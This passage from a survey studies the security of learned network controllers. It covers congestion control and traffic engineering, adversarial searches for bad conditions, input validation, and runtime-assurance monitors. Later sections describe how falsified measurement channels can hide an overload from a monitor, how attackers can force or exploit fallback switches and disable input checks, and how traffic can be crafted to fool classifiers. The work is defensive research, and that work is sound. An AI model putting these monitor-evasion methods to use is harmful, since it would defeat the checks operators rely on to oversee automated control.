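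The learned controllers also kept their links busy, but their queues were longer. On the trace made for Cubic, packets waited 72 milliseconds on average with Orca and 79 with Canopy, compared with 44 for Cubic and 17 for Vegas. A video call might suffer more from that delay than from a moderate loss of bandwidth. LP's large fall is partly deliberate, because its designers meant it for background transfers that give way to other traffic.

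To keep the traces plausible, *CCLab* limits the average change in bandwidth per step to 48 megabits per second, within a range of 1 to 96. This rules out constant jumps between the extremes, but it is a loose limit. Choosing the bandwidth uniformly at random from that range at every step would give an average change of only about 32.

Even so, the result has a plausible explanation. In the measurements, Orca's and Canopy's congestion windows changed far more sharply, and in the examples that the paper shows, Orca's followed changes in bandwidth much more closely than Cubic's. The developers had first guessed that learned controllers might do better because they adjust the window more smoothly.

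### Why ReGuard and CCLab disagree

The two studies did not test any of the same learned controllers. Sage has neither Orca's conventional TCP framework nor Canopy's training for robustness, so it could actually be more fragile.

The reference points differ too. *CCLab* compares each controller with its own performance on random traces, which isn't regret. Vegas used only 65 per cent of the bandwidth on those traces, but this doesn't count against it because the score measures only the further fall. Under this method, Sage's average loss of 41 per cent in random scenarios would likewise become part of its baseline.

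The searches also covered different conditions. *CCLab* varied only bandwidth and fixed the link delay at 10 milliseconds. ReGuard could also vary loss and delay for Sage, and Sage's worst reported result against BBR involved loss on a fast link, which a bandwidth-only search could not have set up directly.

LP shows how much these choices can matter. It lost the most bandwidth of any controller in *CCLab*, but Ahmed and colleagues rank it among the hardest to degrade when only throughput counts. LP's design was the same in both studies, but they used different references and different ranges of delay.

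The differences in reference and search range between the studies are therefore large enough to explain their contrasting results, even if learned and hand-designed controllers do not differ in general. No experiment has separated the effects of reference and search range from those of the controllers themselves. That would require running the same search, with the same limits, against Sage, Orca, Canopy, BBR and Cubic, and scoring each against the best of the others.

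There is no good evidence that learned congestion controllers are weaker as a group, and there is limited evidence that two of them maintain bandwidth better. Traffic engineering is different because the usual alternative is an exact solver, which has no regret if it receives the right traffic matrix and finishes in time. LMTE and Teal are weaker than the solver on a small network such as B4, where it is fast enough. On very large networks, the solver's delay causes a loss of its own, which the gaps LENS measured don't include.

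### When a bad condition becomes an attack

A bad condition is a security finding only if a stated attacker can cause it. None of these searches started from such an attacker. *CCLab* says that its altered-signal test doesn't model realistic attackers and that its bandwidth test doesn't assume one. For example, an attacker who delays packets can raise the minimum round-trip time but can't reduce it below the path's real delay, so half of the range *CCLab* allows is out of reach.

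A man in the middle could exploit Sage's weakness to loss on a fast link by dropping a few packets without delaying the rest. An attacker with only a rented machine has to fill a queue to cause loss, which usually raises the delay too, and Sage might respond reasonably to the two together. The sudden drop in capacity is easier for this attacker to imitate, because a burst of competing traffic can take most of a shared link. A test of this attack would have to send the burst through the same queue as Sage's packets instead of changing the link's capacity.

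The BBR bug may be more exposed to attack. A man-in-the-middle attacker could delay packets for a second and then forward newer ones without delay, which is close to the pattern that triggered the bug. The attacker wouldn't need to read or forge any packets.

The search in LENS can set every demand in the traffic matrix, whereas a customer of the network controls only the demands between its own machines. A gap of 9 or 15 per cent therefore points to a weakness in the controller, but a particular customer might be able to do much less damage. Restricting the search to that customer's demands would measure that damage.

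Park's failure comes closest to something an ordinary user could cause. It occurs when short bursts of large jobs are followed by many small ones, and anyone who submits jobs can choose their size and timing. But the search controlled all the jobs, so it is unclear what share an attacker would need to control.

To find a realistic attack, a search would also have to control only the attacker's transfers and score only the delay to everyone else's. *ADFAT* (Schmidt, Zerwas and Kellerer, 2023) searched over the start time of each transfer, which senders do control. It simulated a datacentre network with eight racks of servers and no learned controller, where the connections between racks change on a fixed schedule. The search raised the average completion time by 22.6 per cent, largely by starting transfers just after the network had made its routing decisions, so that they had to wait for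 the next round. But it chose the start times of all 56 transfers and averaged the delay over the same 56, so an attacker who copied this pattern with their own transfers might mostly slow themselves down.

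## What developers tested, and why attackers were rarely included

Most of the searches described so far came from researchers who hadn't built the controllers they tested. The developers mostly tested ordinary traffic, broken links and random changes in demand. The table compares the published tests of four traffic-engineering systems. TELGEN is the model that Zhou and colleagues trained to imitate a classical solver. OnlineTE, by Ghavidel and colleagues, spreads the optimisation across the switches and is a useful comparison because it has no learned model.

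| System | Average performance | Link failures | Changes in demand | Drift over weeks | Deliberate attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTE | Recorded traffic from three networks, synthetic traffic on three more | 1 to 20 random links | Each demand changed at random by up to 35% | Four weeks without retraining | No |
| Teal | Recorded Microsoft traffic | 1 or 2 links on a small network, 50 to 200 on a large one | Noise with up to 20 times the usual variance, and shifts of traffic between site pairs | No | No |
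| TELGEN | Random and real network layouts | No | Ranges of demand that were not in the training data | No | No |
| OnlineTE | Synthetic traffic on an emulated network of about 750 sites | 1 to 7 random links per five minutes, on average | 5% of demands changed at random every 20 seconds | No model to go out of date | No |

None of the four includes an attacker. Perry and colleagues list limitations of DOTE, such as its lack of special treatment for delay-sensitive traffic, and Zhou and colleagues list limitations of TELGEN, such as its unsuitability for mobile networks. Neither list mentions attackers or false measurements.

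OnlineTE doesn't use machine learning, but its developers also left attackers out of their tests. The system recomputes routes whenever demand changes, and in the tests it sometimes hadn't finished before demand changed again 20 seconds later. Someone who turned heavy traffic on and off every few seconds might keep it permanently behind. The tests changed demand randomly at a fixed interval, so they can't measure how much harm that would do.

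### Why tolerance of chance is not security

DOTE went through the widest range of tests. In one, Perry and colleagues multiplied every demand by a random factor between 0.65 and 1.35. DOTE's MLU on GEANT, a European research network with 23 sites, then averaged 3.8 per cent above the optimum. The same test on two other networks is less informative, because their traffic was synthetic and DOTE stayed within about 0.6 per cent of the optimum at every noise level.

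Because the random factors are independent, most of the changes cancel out. If a link carries 100 equal demands and each varies by up to 35 per cent, the total load typically varies by only about 2 per cent. An attacker who controlled all 100 could raise the total by the full 35 per cent. Few attackers control that many demands, but a handful of rented machines can change the demand between two sites that exchange little traffic by far more than the test allowed.

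The average also hides the cases an attacker would look for. With the strongest noise, DOTE was 0.01 per cent above the optimum in the median case, but 13 per cent above it at the 90th percentile and up to 28 per cent at the 99th. GEANT's records contain a traffic matrix every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, so a one-in-a-hundred case would occur by chance about once a day. An attacker would try to cause one in every interval, but it is unclear whether anyone could, because the noise changed all 506 demands at once. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since the optimum assumes perfect knowledge of the next demands.

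The noise may not even have reached the model's input. Perry and colleagues describe changing the demands that arrive after each decision in their main text, but in the appendix they describe changing the test set, which would include the 12 matrices the model reads. Only the appendix version tests how the model reacts to altered input.

Random link failures have a similar weakness as a security test. Perry and colleagues tried 1,700 random failure cases on Microsoft's network. In a network with 200 links, three links can fail together in 1,313,400 ways, so 1,700 tests of triple failures would cover about 0.13 per cent of them. That is enough to estimate average performance, but it would almost certainly miss the worst combination, and an attacker who can take over switches or cut cables can choose which links fail. Random failures also barely test the learned part of DOTE, because DOTE uses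 a fixed rule to move traffic off a failed path.

In the drift test, DOTE ran on four weeks of recorded traffic without retraining. On GEANT, with eight paths per pair of sites, its average gap from the optimum grew from 1.4 per cent in the first week to 3.1 per cent in the fourth. Nobody had altered the traffic to mislead DOTE. The model also never trained on the later traffic, so the test provides no evidence about poisoning.

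When Xu and colleagues tested Teal with their strongest random noise, it fell 2.3 per cent behind the best conventional method they tried. In a later search, with demands capped at training levels, Alizadeh and colleagues found the 9.4 per cent gap on B4. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they use different networks and measures. But the random tests showed no sign of a loss like the one the search found.

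### Which learned controllers carry live traffic

DOTE and Teal came from teams that included Microsoft researchers, and both used Microsoft's traffic records. Neither team reports using its model to steer a live network.

Operators' accounts suggest that learned routing was still unusual in large networks a few years ago. In *Towards AI/ML-Driven Network Traffic Engineering*, Alam, Kolar and Thottan (2024) of Amazon Web Services surveyed the field and called the success of machine learning in networking, including automated actions, "arguably underwhelming" compared with its success in vision and language. They wrote that models commonly raised alerts or made local decisions about one link or device, but did not commonly route traffic across a large network. They attributed this to unpredictable traffic, local changes with distant effects, and data that different operators hold in different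 formats.

More recent accounts also describe conventional control. Ghavidel and colleagues (2026) write that most deployed traffic-engineering systems use a central controller, and that most rely on heuristics, fast methods that don't guarantee the best answer. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes the network that joins Meta's datacentres as eight parallel networks, called planes, each with a central controller that computes paths. Meta's engineers recently added unequal splitting of traffic between planes and faster local rerouting after failures, both established routing techniques.

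This evidence covers only a few companies, and a network with a conventional controller may still use a learned model to forecast demand. But it suggests that attackers have had few learned wide-area controllers to target so far, so a lack of reported attacks would be poor evidence that these controllers are safe.

An operator might also fail to recognise an attack. Meta probes its network continuously and counts a minute as bad for a pair of regions and a class of traffic if average packet loss exceeds 0.1 per cent. For the lowest class, the target allows 1 per cent of minutes to be bad across the whole network. A hypothetical network with 20 regions has 380 ordered pairs, so an attack that made every minute of a day bad for this class between one pair would use only about a quarter of that day's allowance. Engineers might well notice the attack in other ways, but the network would still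 meet its target.

Meta's account also suggests that its network is losing the spare capacity that would limit the harm from a misled controller. Demand is growing faster than capacity. Between June 2021 and July 2022, the number of situations where the next major failure could have caused a loss of high-priority traffic rose tenfold.

### Why developers left attackers out

Only Xu and colleagues come close to explaining why they left out attackers. They did not test "massively unforeseen demands" because they consider these less of a concern in cloud networks than in Internet providers' networks. Cloud networks have bandwidth brokers, which gauge demand and enforce limits on it, and the controller can soon correct its decision.

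Both points partly hold against an attacker. A broker that limits each customer also limits injected traffic, and a single burst does harm only until the controller reacts. But an attacker can send another burst, and brokers don't cover all traffic. Perry and colleagues point out that brokers can't manage demand from unmodified customer software, and say DOTE has the advantage of not needing brokers. So the protection that Xu and colleagues rely on is weakest where outsiders' traffic enters the network. An operator could still limit that traffic at the edge, an option Perry and colleagues mention.

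The other explanations are inferences from how developers designed their tests.

#### Scores based on averages

TELGEN's main result is a gap of less than 3 per cent from the optimum, averaged over the cases in each test set. The test set for the largest real network had 500 cases, so a complete failure in one of them would have added only 0.2 percentage points to the average. Perry and colleagues were more careful and plotted the full range of DOTE's results, from best to worst. However, the results on recorded traffic cover only the conditions in the recording, and other traffic could produce worse ones.

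Perry and colleagues compared DOTE with demand-oblivious routing, an older method that picks a fixed split to limit the damage from the worst possible traffic matrix. Since the split never changes, nobody can steer it by sending traffic. DOTE did much better on recorded traffic, but they did not compare the two on hostile traffic, so they measured the performance lost to worst-case protection without measuring its benefit under attack. COPE, a compromise that also takes past traffic into account, got closer to DOTE but was too slow for large networks. Its preparatory calculation for a network of 50 sites hadn't finished after ten hours.

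Even average scores depend heavily on who sets up the test. Zhou and colleagues retrained Teal on the B4 network and reported that it fell 26 per cent short of the optimum, compared with 3 per cent for TELGEN. Alizadeh and colleagues found Teal almost optimal on ordinary traffic in the same network. Zhou and colleagues attribute Teal's poor result to training data that covered too few pairs of sites. They also scaled down each solution as a whole until no link was over capacity, so one badly overfilled link could greatly lower the score.

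#### Trust in measurements

The developers of all four systems assume that someone can supply or measure the traffic demands correctly, apart from ordinary error. Zhou and colleagues state that the demands are either given or predicted by a separate system. This division of labour is normal and may explain why nobody tested falsified telemetry. It can't explain why nobody tested injected traffic, because injected traffic is measured accurately.

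#### The difficulty of testing

Operators have good reason not to let researchers attack a live network, but researchers can test an attack on recorded traffic. Perry and colleagues edited recorded traffic on a computer for their noise test. They could have tested an attack the same way, by editing only the demands between two sites and choosing the edits to do harm. Their code is public, as is that of Xu and colleagues, so other researchers can run such a test too.

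Proving that a controller is safe against every possible input is much harder than testing it, and may be impractical for a large neural network, but a test can find weaknesses without such a proof. The difficulty is a better excuse for leaving out attackers in congestion control, where each decision changes the next measurements, than in traffic engineering.

Developers may also have seen gradient attacks, like the one on the O-RAN xApp that calculated the most harmful small changes, as unrealistic. Such attacks often produce inputs that no real network could. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics against systems with machine learning, and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against the more elaborate attacks in research papers.

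That is a good reason to doubt the damage figures from gradient attacks, but it doesn't justify leaving attackers out. A tester can send bursts between two sites, or switch traffic on and off in step with the controller, without calculating gradients. Realistic inputs are also easier to define in traffic engineering than in mobile networks. The tester can limit the changes to demands the attacker controls and to the amount of traffic the attacker's machines can send.

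#### No standard attacker to copy

Meier and colleagues sorted attackers by their privileges in 2019, but their scheme doesn't specify how much traffic to give an attacker of a learned traffic-engineering system or how to score the damage. But developers could follow earlier tests when they tested failures. Xu and colleagues took their most extreme failure scenarios from an earlier paper, and Ghavidel and colleagues justified their number of failures by comparing it with the one or two in Teal's tests.

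Developers may have left out attackers because they repeat the tests that earlier papers used, partly so that readers can compare the results. This explanation seems the most convincing because it fits OnlineTE as well as the learned systems. Few systems were in service, so developers probably had little reason to invent a new test.

Companies may also have tested attacks and kept the results confidential. Outsiders can't check this, and confidential results wouldn't help another operator who adopts the published design.

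### Was the omission reasonable?

Leaving attackers out of the tests was reasonable for an early prototype, because there is little point in attacking a controller that fails on ordinary traffic. Perry and colleagues found that an earlier controller trained by reinforcement learning routed traffic extremely poorly even on Abilene, a research network with only 11 sites. Researchers can also look for weaknesses after a design has proved useful, and to some extent they did. Michael Schapira, one of DOTE's developers, also worked on Namyar and colleagues' 2024 paper on finding weaknesses in learned systems. Ghavidel and colleagues, including Namyar, cite that paper as evidence that learned methods can perform poorly in the worst case.

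By 2019, researchers had described how outsiders could manipulate networks that react to traffic, and had searched automatically for conditions that learned controllers handle badly. The developers of DOTE and Teal could have read both lines of work before publishing, and could have stated in one sentence that they had not tested attacks.

Developers' growing ambitions have also weakened the case for waiting. Xu and colleagues call Teal a compelling choice for production systems, but acknowledge that it essentially overfits to its own network and usual demands, and may struggle with very different ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a software company could train a general model on small or random networks and ship it to operators, who would need to fine-tune it only slightly. An attacker could then buy the software, look for weaknesses in private and try them on other customers' networks.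 A company selling such a model should test it against an attacker before the first customer installs it.

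## Input checks and runtime guards

Testing won't find every weakness in a learned controller, so an operator also needs to limit the harm from the ones that remain. Meier and colleagues proposed pairing each traffic-driven system, which they call the driver, with a supervisor. The supervisor checks whether the driver's measurements are plausible and limits what the driver may do next.

They suggest three ways to get more trustworthy measurements and acknowledge that each has drawbacks. Authentication would require changes to widely used protocols and cryptography that programmable switches couldn't perform at the time. It also wouldn't stop a tool like Marionette, which misdirects genuine packets. Comparing several measurements isn't possible for every application, and it is hard to know whether one attacker could alter them all. Sending test packets to confirm a measurement takes time,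 which removes much of the benefit of a fast system such as Blink.

Limiting the driver's decisions involves a similar trade-off. The supervisor needs a model of how the network normally behaves, and such a model is too complex to run inside a switch at the speed packets arrive. The driver reacts more slowly if it waits for an outside supervisor to check each decision, but a harmful decision can take effect before the check if it doesn't wait.

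Meier and colleagues sketched, but did not test, a check for each of the three systems they had attacked. Blink could compare the timing of retransmissions with the timing expected after a real failure, given the senders' round-trip times. PCC could check whether losses always occur in the same kind of trial. Pytheas could set aside clients whose reports are far worse than the rest of their group's.

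The Pytheas check would make the attack harder but would not prevent it. In the earlier invented example, site A truly scores 80 and site B scores 75. An attacker who reports scores of zero must control just over 6 per cent of A's viewers to move the group to B. If the check discards scores below 60, the attacker can still report exactly 60, but must then control just over 25 per cent.

### Outages caused by wrong inputs

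Controllers also receive wrong measurements when nobody is attacking them. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) examines all the major outages over five years in one large cloud provider's wide-area network. Wrong inputs to a controller that was itself working correctly were a root cause of more than a third of these outages, a larger share than any other cause.

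The faults arose in several places:

- A router bug duplicated some telemetry messages, and one copy reported that no packets had arrived. The control software took working interfaces for broken ones and stopped using them.
- A new version of the software that measures demand added up traffic wrongly. The controller planned routes for only part of the traffic, which caused severe congestion.
- The software that maps the network ignored part of a router's signal that it should carry no traffic. The controller counted on capacity that wasn't available.

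*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes another outage. Mapping software failed to wait for every router to respond, so the controller received a map that was missing about a third of the network's capacity. It then throttled traffic that the real network could have carried. The operator's checks rejected an empty map or an empty region, but every region on this map still had some capacity. A stricter fixed rule might have caught the error, but it might also reject a correct map after a disaster disabled many routers.

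### A conservation check, worked through

A better check compares the controller's inputs with what routers measure at that moment. Traffic that enters a router should also leave it, apart from lost packets and small timing errors. The 2024 paper gives an example in which the two counters on a link into router B disagree. B's other counters record 23 units of traffic entering and 75 and 24 leaving. If $x$ is the true load on the disputed link, then

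$$x + 23 = 75 + 24,\qquad x = 76$$

The checker can now discard the faulty counter and use the repaired values to check the traffic matrix. The demands from each router should add up to the traffic that enters the network there, and the demands to it should add up to the traffic that leaves there. On Abilene, which has 12 routers, this gives 24 checks on a matrix of 144 entries. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, the checks caught 99.2 per cent of matrices with two entries set to zero, and all of those with three or more.

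An attacker can falsify the matrix without changing these totals. If the attacker raises the demands from A to C and from B to D by 10 each, and lowers those from A to D and from B to C by 10 each, every router's totals stay the same, so all 24 checks pass.

CrossCheck, which Krentsel and colleagues built later, makes this harder by checking individual links. It uses the routers' forwarding tables to calculate the load that the reported demands should put on each link, then compares this with the link's counters. The swap would then cause a mismatch on links that carry only some of the four demands.

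The comparison has to tolerate a lot of noise, partly because routes can change during measurement. In the production network, the calculated and measured loads were within 5.6 per cent of each other on 75 per cent of links, but at the 95th percentile they differed by 15.3 per cent. CrossCheck therefore repairs doubtful counters by a vote among five estimates of each link's load. It then accepts the traffic matrix if the calculated load is within 5.6 per cent of the repaired load on more than 71.4 per cent of links.

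| Test of CrossCheck | Result |
|---|---|
| Four weeks of live data | No false alarms, and it found the one known fault |
| Simulation with 2–3% of total demand missing | Detected 74% of cases |
| Simulation with 5% or more of total demand missing | Detected every case |
| Simulation with up to 30% of counters set to zero | No false alarms |
| Simulation with up to 4% of routers reporting no forwarding tables | No false alarms |

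In the live fault, a software update doubled every demand in one copy of the database. Staff took most of three days to notice, while CrossCheck's score dropped sharply as soon as the fault began. The live controller used a different copy, so users weren't affected. One fault is too few to estimate a detection rate, but four weeks without a false alarm is good evidence that engineers could tolerate the system. Each check also takes only about ten seconds.

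### Why consistent inputs can still be hostile

The simulations modelled bugs, including bugs that affect every counter on a router, but not attackers trying to avoid detection. In the five years of outages, Krentsel and colleagues found no case in which two of the three kinds of router signal they use failed together. This is reassuring about accidental failures, but an attacker who controls several routers can falsify different signals so that they agree.

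CrossCheck also looks for widespread errors, so it could miss a narrow attack. Its settings imply that about 75 per cent of links pass in normal operation, and the alarm goes off when that share falls to 71.4 per cent. In a network of 1,000 links, a false input that disturbs fewer than about 36 of them could go unnoticed. In the developers' illustration, one demand crosses about 20 links, so an attacker might be able to falsify a single large demand without setting off the alarm.

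An attacker who can rewrite the whole traffic matrix could pick a false one that matches every counter. A network of 100 routers has about 10,000 demands but perhaps only 1,000 links, so many different matrices produce the same link loads. Once the controller installed new routes, the false matrix would probably no longer match the counters, and the attacker would have to calculate another.

Injected traffic passes these checks without any such effort because the packets are real, and the sender's computer, the first router and every link along the path all count the same ones. For a controller like DOTE, input validation could keep many falsified matrices out of the model's input and its training records, but injected traffic would remain in both.

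### A monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance limits the controller's effects instead of certifying its inputs. It combines a learned policy that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback that engineers have verified, and a monitor that determines when to switch between them. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which let engineers upgrade control software while keeping a safe older version ready.

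The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the network becomes unsafe, because the fallback needs time to act. If overload begins at 1 on some scale, the fallback might recover only from 0.8 or below, so the monitor might switch at 0.6. The fallback also needs more control over the network than the policy it replaces, or it can't undo what that policy did.

Most proofs that this arrangement is safe assume that the monitor knows the true state of the network, or that its errors are random. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, asks what happens when an attacker chooses the errors. The paper models the loads of neighbouring mobile cells as

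$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+w_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k+v_k+a_k$$

Here $x_k$ is how far each cell's load is from its target at step $k$, $u_k$ is the controller's action and $w_k$ is an outside disturbance. The matrix $A$ describes how load persists and spreads between cells, and $B$ describes the effect of the action. The monitor receives the measurements $y_k$, which depend on the loads through $C$ and include noise $v_k$ and the attacker's changes $a_k$.

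The attacker can put any value on up to $q$ measurement channels and can influence the learned policy's decisions. The main theorem also assumes that all other measurements are exact, the monitor reacts instantly, and the attacker always controls the same channels. Under these conditions, a monitor that never interrupts the policy inside the permitted range can guarantee safety if and only if the network is "$2q$-sparse observable", meaning that the measurements over time still determine every load after any $2q$ channels are removed.

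The number is $2q$ because the monitor has no information about which channels are false. If three meters measure the same load and one is false, the other two agree, which exposes the false one. If there are only two meters and they disagree, the monitor can't determine which is false.

### How two false channels hide an overload

Al-Eryani's main example has six cells in a ring. Phone reports provide one measurement per cell, and the base stations provide two more counters that phones can't forge. If the cells are numbered 1 to 6 and the trusted counters are at cells 1 and 4, the network tolerates one false channel but not two.

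The attack on it works as follows:

1. The compromised policy raises the load in cells 2 and 3 and lowers it by the same amount in cells 5 and 6.
2. Cells 1 and 4 each have one neighbour whose load is rising and one whose load is falling. The effects cancel, so the trusted counters show nothing unusual.
3. The attacker falsifies the reports from cells 2 and 3 to make them look normal.
4. The monitor sees unusual reports only from cells 5 and 6. Either the shift is real and the reports from 2 and 3 are false, or all is well and the reports from 5 and 6 are false.

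Both explanations involve two false channels and fit the measurements exactly, so more computing power wouldn't help the monitor choose between them. The table shows how five monitors responded to the attack. A deviation of 1 counts as overload.

| How the monitor decides | Largest deviation | Switch to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation the attacker prefers | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits one estimate to all the measurements by least squares, the usual practice | 0.77 | Step 14 |
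| Switches if the explanations conflict | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switches if any explanation is too close to overload | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Same rule, but with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The very large deviations come from the linear model, which lets a load grow without limit, so they aren't predictions for a real cell. The least-squares monitor also kept the network safe, but nobody had designed this attack to defeat it. Each monitor that kept the network safe would have switched unnecessarily at the same moment if the harmless explanation had been true, because its measurements would have been identical.

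The operator can avoid this drawback by putting trusted counters in the right places. In Al-Eryani's tests, three trusted counters could determine every load on their own, so all six phone channels could be false. The third counter may not be necessary, because counters at cells 1 and 2 would also be enough. In this ring, no hidden pattern can be zero at two neighbouring cells and stay zero there. Al-Eryani's search for the best placement also found that two counters were enough. The attack could work because the counters were spread as far apart as possible, which seems the natural choice.

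A monitor can also tolerate more false channels if the safety requirement is weaker. When Al-Eryani defined safety as a limit on total load, the ring tolerated three false channels instead of one. But one cell can be overloaded while the total stays within the limit, so this definition is suitable only if the total is what matters to the operator.

A monitor that reads attacked measurements can still protect the network if the measurements the attacker can't alter are enough to detect an approaching overload. If the monitor doesn't know which measurements those are, it needs enough extra measurements to override the false ones. Otherwise, it has to switch whenever danger is possible, and some of those switches will be unnecessary.

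### Noise and imperfect models

With noisy measurements, the monitor that considers every explanation still keeps the network safe, provided the noise and the number of false channels stay within the assumed limits. But it can avoid needless switches only if

$$\gamma \ge \frac{2\bar v}{\tau-\tau_0}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how clearly a dangerous change shows up with the worst $2q$ channels removed, and $\bar v$ is the largest total noise over the monitor's observation window. The monitor switches at $\tau$, and the operator wants the learned policy to run undisturbed up to $\tau_0$. In Al-Eryani's example, $\gamma$ is 0.913, $\tau$ is 0.30 and $\tau_0$ is 0.20, so the condition fails once $\bar v$ exceeds about 0.046.

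An operator who estimates the network model from data can easily overestimate the network's protection. With a 0.14 per cent error in the fitted model, an exact test gave the ring's tolerance as three false channels, when the true number was one. The hidden pattern depends on the ring's perfect symmetry, which even a tiny error breaks in the fitted model. Ignoring values of $\gamma$ below 0.001 gave the right answer.

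The attacker also needs an accurate model. The false measurements exposed the attack in 92 per cent of trials when the attacker's model was off by 1 per cent, and in 76 per cent when it was off by 0.5 per cent. Operators can gain some protection by keeping network details secret, but an attacker who observes the network for long enough may learn them.

Al-Eryani separately tested an attacker who adds real load to one cell without forging anything. The system stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but failed at 5. The monitor detected the overload and correctly switched to the fallback, but the fallback couldn't handle that much traffic. A guard therefore limits the harm from injected traffic only when the load is within the fallback's capacity.

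The proof is more convincing than the experiments, most of which use a small linear model. Al-Eryani has not yet released the code, and the work on reaction time is in a companion paper still in preparation. That paper also considers an attacker who keeps changing which channels are false. According to Al-Eryani, such an attacker defeats some systems that withstand one who always falsifies the same channels.

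### Guards for several controllers

A mobile network may run many controllers at once. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) surveys the research on guarding them and finds that Simplex, which was built to protect a single system such as a vehicle, doesn't transfer directly. In a network, one controller may adjust radio settings every few milliseconds while another moves services between datacentres over minutes or hours.

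Decisions that are safe alone can be harmful in combination. For example, an energy controller might switch off equipment because demand is low, when another controller needs that equipment for an expected rise in traffic. A decision that passes a safety check can also become unsafe if another controller changes the network before the decision takes effect. O-RAN's existing methods mostly use fixed rules that block one of the conflicting actions, or undo a change after performance has dropped.

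Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision, such as the available capacity or the absence of a conflicting action, and rechecking the decision when an assumption changes. They offer an initial design and list its experimental evaluation as an open problem. An attacker would make that evaluation harder, since forcing one controller into fallback could break the assumptions of several others.

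### Attacks on the guard

The most direct way to defeat a guard, including ReGuard's rules, is to feed it the same false measurements as the controller. Adding more software that relies on those measurements doesn't help. Al-Eryani built a monitor that scores learned agents by how well their reports agree. It caught an agent that was wrong, whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when every agent reported honestly on falsified measurements, no score fell below 0.48, and the network left its safe range.

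An attacker can also avoid the guard by causing harm that it isn't meant to detect. If a monitor switches when the maximum link utilisation (MLU) reaches 0.9, an attack that raises MLU from 0.5 to 0.85 doesn't trigger it, even if all of the increase is regret. The monitor also wouldn't react if the attacker diverted traffic to a link with plenty of spare capacity in order to eavesdrop on it.

Some attackers may want the guard to switch to the fallback. Al-Eryani's analysis implies that anyone who can push the network to the trigger point can force this switch at will, and even a better monitor would not prevent this. The harm depends on how much worse the fallback performs. On the 754-site network where Teal outperformed the conventional solver, forcing a switch to that solver would reduce the share of demand satisfied by 3.4 percentage points, while on a small network the loss would be negligible.

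The fallback may have its own weaknesses. If a guard for Sage switched to Cubic, a man-in-the-middle attacker could force the switch and then drop a few packets, which Cubic would treat as a sign of congestion. Hand-designed controllers can also fail badly, so engineers should test the fallback as carefully as the policy it replaces.

An attacker can also exploit the rule for switching back to the learned policy. If the monitor restores the policy as soon as conditions improve, the attacker can make the network alternate between two sets of routes. If the monitor keeps the fallback on for an hour after each alarm, one short burst an hour is enough to keep the learned policy off.

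Operators face a similar choice when an input check fails. Krentsel and colleagues suggest either reusing the last accepted input or alerting an engineer. If the operator reuses the last input, an attacker who can cause false alarms could keep the controller working from old demands. In CrossCheck's simulations, false alarms began when more than 4 per cent of routers reported no forwarding tables, which is five routers in a network of 100. The developers recommend skipping validation when this happens, because the fault is easy to recognise. That is sensible for a bug, but an attacker who had taken over five routers could hide their forwarding tables to turn the check off, then falsify the traffic matrix.

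## How to run a rigorous security evaluation

A security evaluation estimates how much harm a specified attacker could do through a controller while the network's checks and guards are running. Before running any attack, the tester should decide which attackers to test, what limits they have and how to score the results. Otherwise it is too easy to see the results and then pick an attacker that the controller handles well.

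### Harms, attackers and budgets

A rigorous evaluation starts with the people and services that depend on the network. For each one, the evaluator writes down the possible harm and a measurement that would reveal it, such as lost packets, delay on calls, extra cost, or the amount of traffic that crosses a link where someone could eavesdrop. Maximum link utilisation (MLU) isn't enough by itself, because diverting traffic to a watched link may not change it.

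Each harm needs its own attack, because a combined score can hide which harm occurred. *CCLab* first rewarded its attacking program for lowering a score that combined throughput, loss and delay. The program mainly lengthened the queues of Orca and Canopy, but it made BBR and Vegas send less, which also shortened their queues. It was therefore unclear which controllers were harmed more, so *CCLab* targeted only bandwidth use in the tests described earlier.

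The next step is to define each attacker by how many machines, links, sensors or records they control, how much traffic they can send, what they know, and how long they can keep trying. An outsider might rent 20 machines at two sites for one week, with each machine able to send 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s). Other attackers worth testing are someone who can falsify a few measurements and a supplier who can alter the training data.

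It helps to run each attack at several levels of attacker traffic, including one well above the expected limit. Operators can then see how the harm grows with the attacker's traffic and decide how much traffic to allow each customer.

### Generating realisable traffic

Research on traffic classifiers offers the clearest method for keeping test inputs realistic. *PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) presents a tool that takes a real sequence of packets and changes it, within an attacker's limits, until a classifier mislabels it.

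A wrong label can lead to a wrong routing decision. In one of Jin and Apostolaki's scenarios, an operator sends games and other real-time traffic down a fast path with little capacity. A hijacked router delays packets of ordinary traffic so that the classifier mistakes it for real-time traffic, and the fast path becomes congested. They tested only the classifiers, on public datasets, so they did not measure congestion.

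Standard attacks change each of a classifier's inputs separately. They can produce a flow whose shortest gap between packets is longer than its longest gap, which no real traffic could match. PANTS avoids this with a solver, a program that either finds numbers that satisfy a list of conditions or reports that none exist. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the features that the classifier reads from the original packets, such as the average gap between them.
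2. Use a standard attack to find feature values that would fool the classifier, whether or not any real traffic could have them.
3. Rank the features by how far the attack moved them.
4. Ask the solver for a packet sequence that matches the top feature and obeys every limit on the attacker.
5. If the solver finds one, keep that feature and add the next. If it doesn't, drop the feature and try the next.
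6. Recalculate the features of each sequence found and run the classifier on them to confirm that it gives the wrong label.

PANTS may drop parts of the standard attack, but it keeps every limit on the attacker. Suppose a flow has gaps of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds between packets, and the attacker may lengthen them by at most 20 per cent in total, or 12 milliseconds. If the standard attack calls for an average gap of 25 milliseconds, the gaps must add up to 75. That requires 15 milliseconds of delay, so the solver reports that no such sequence exists. An average of 23 milliseconds requires only 9, which is within the limit.

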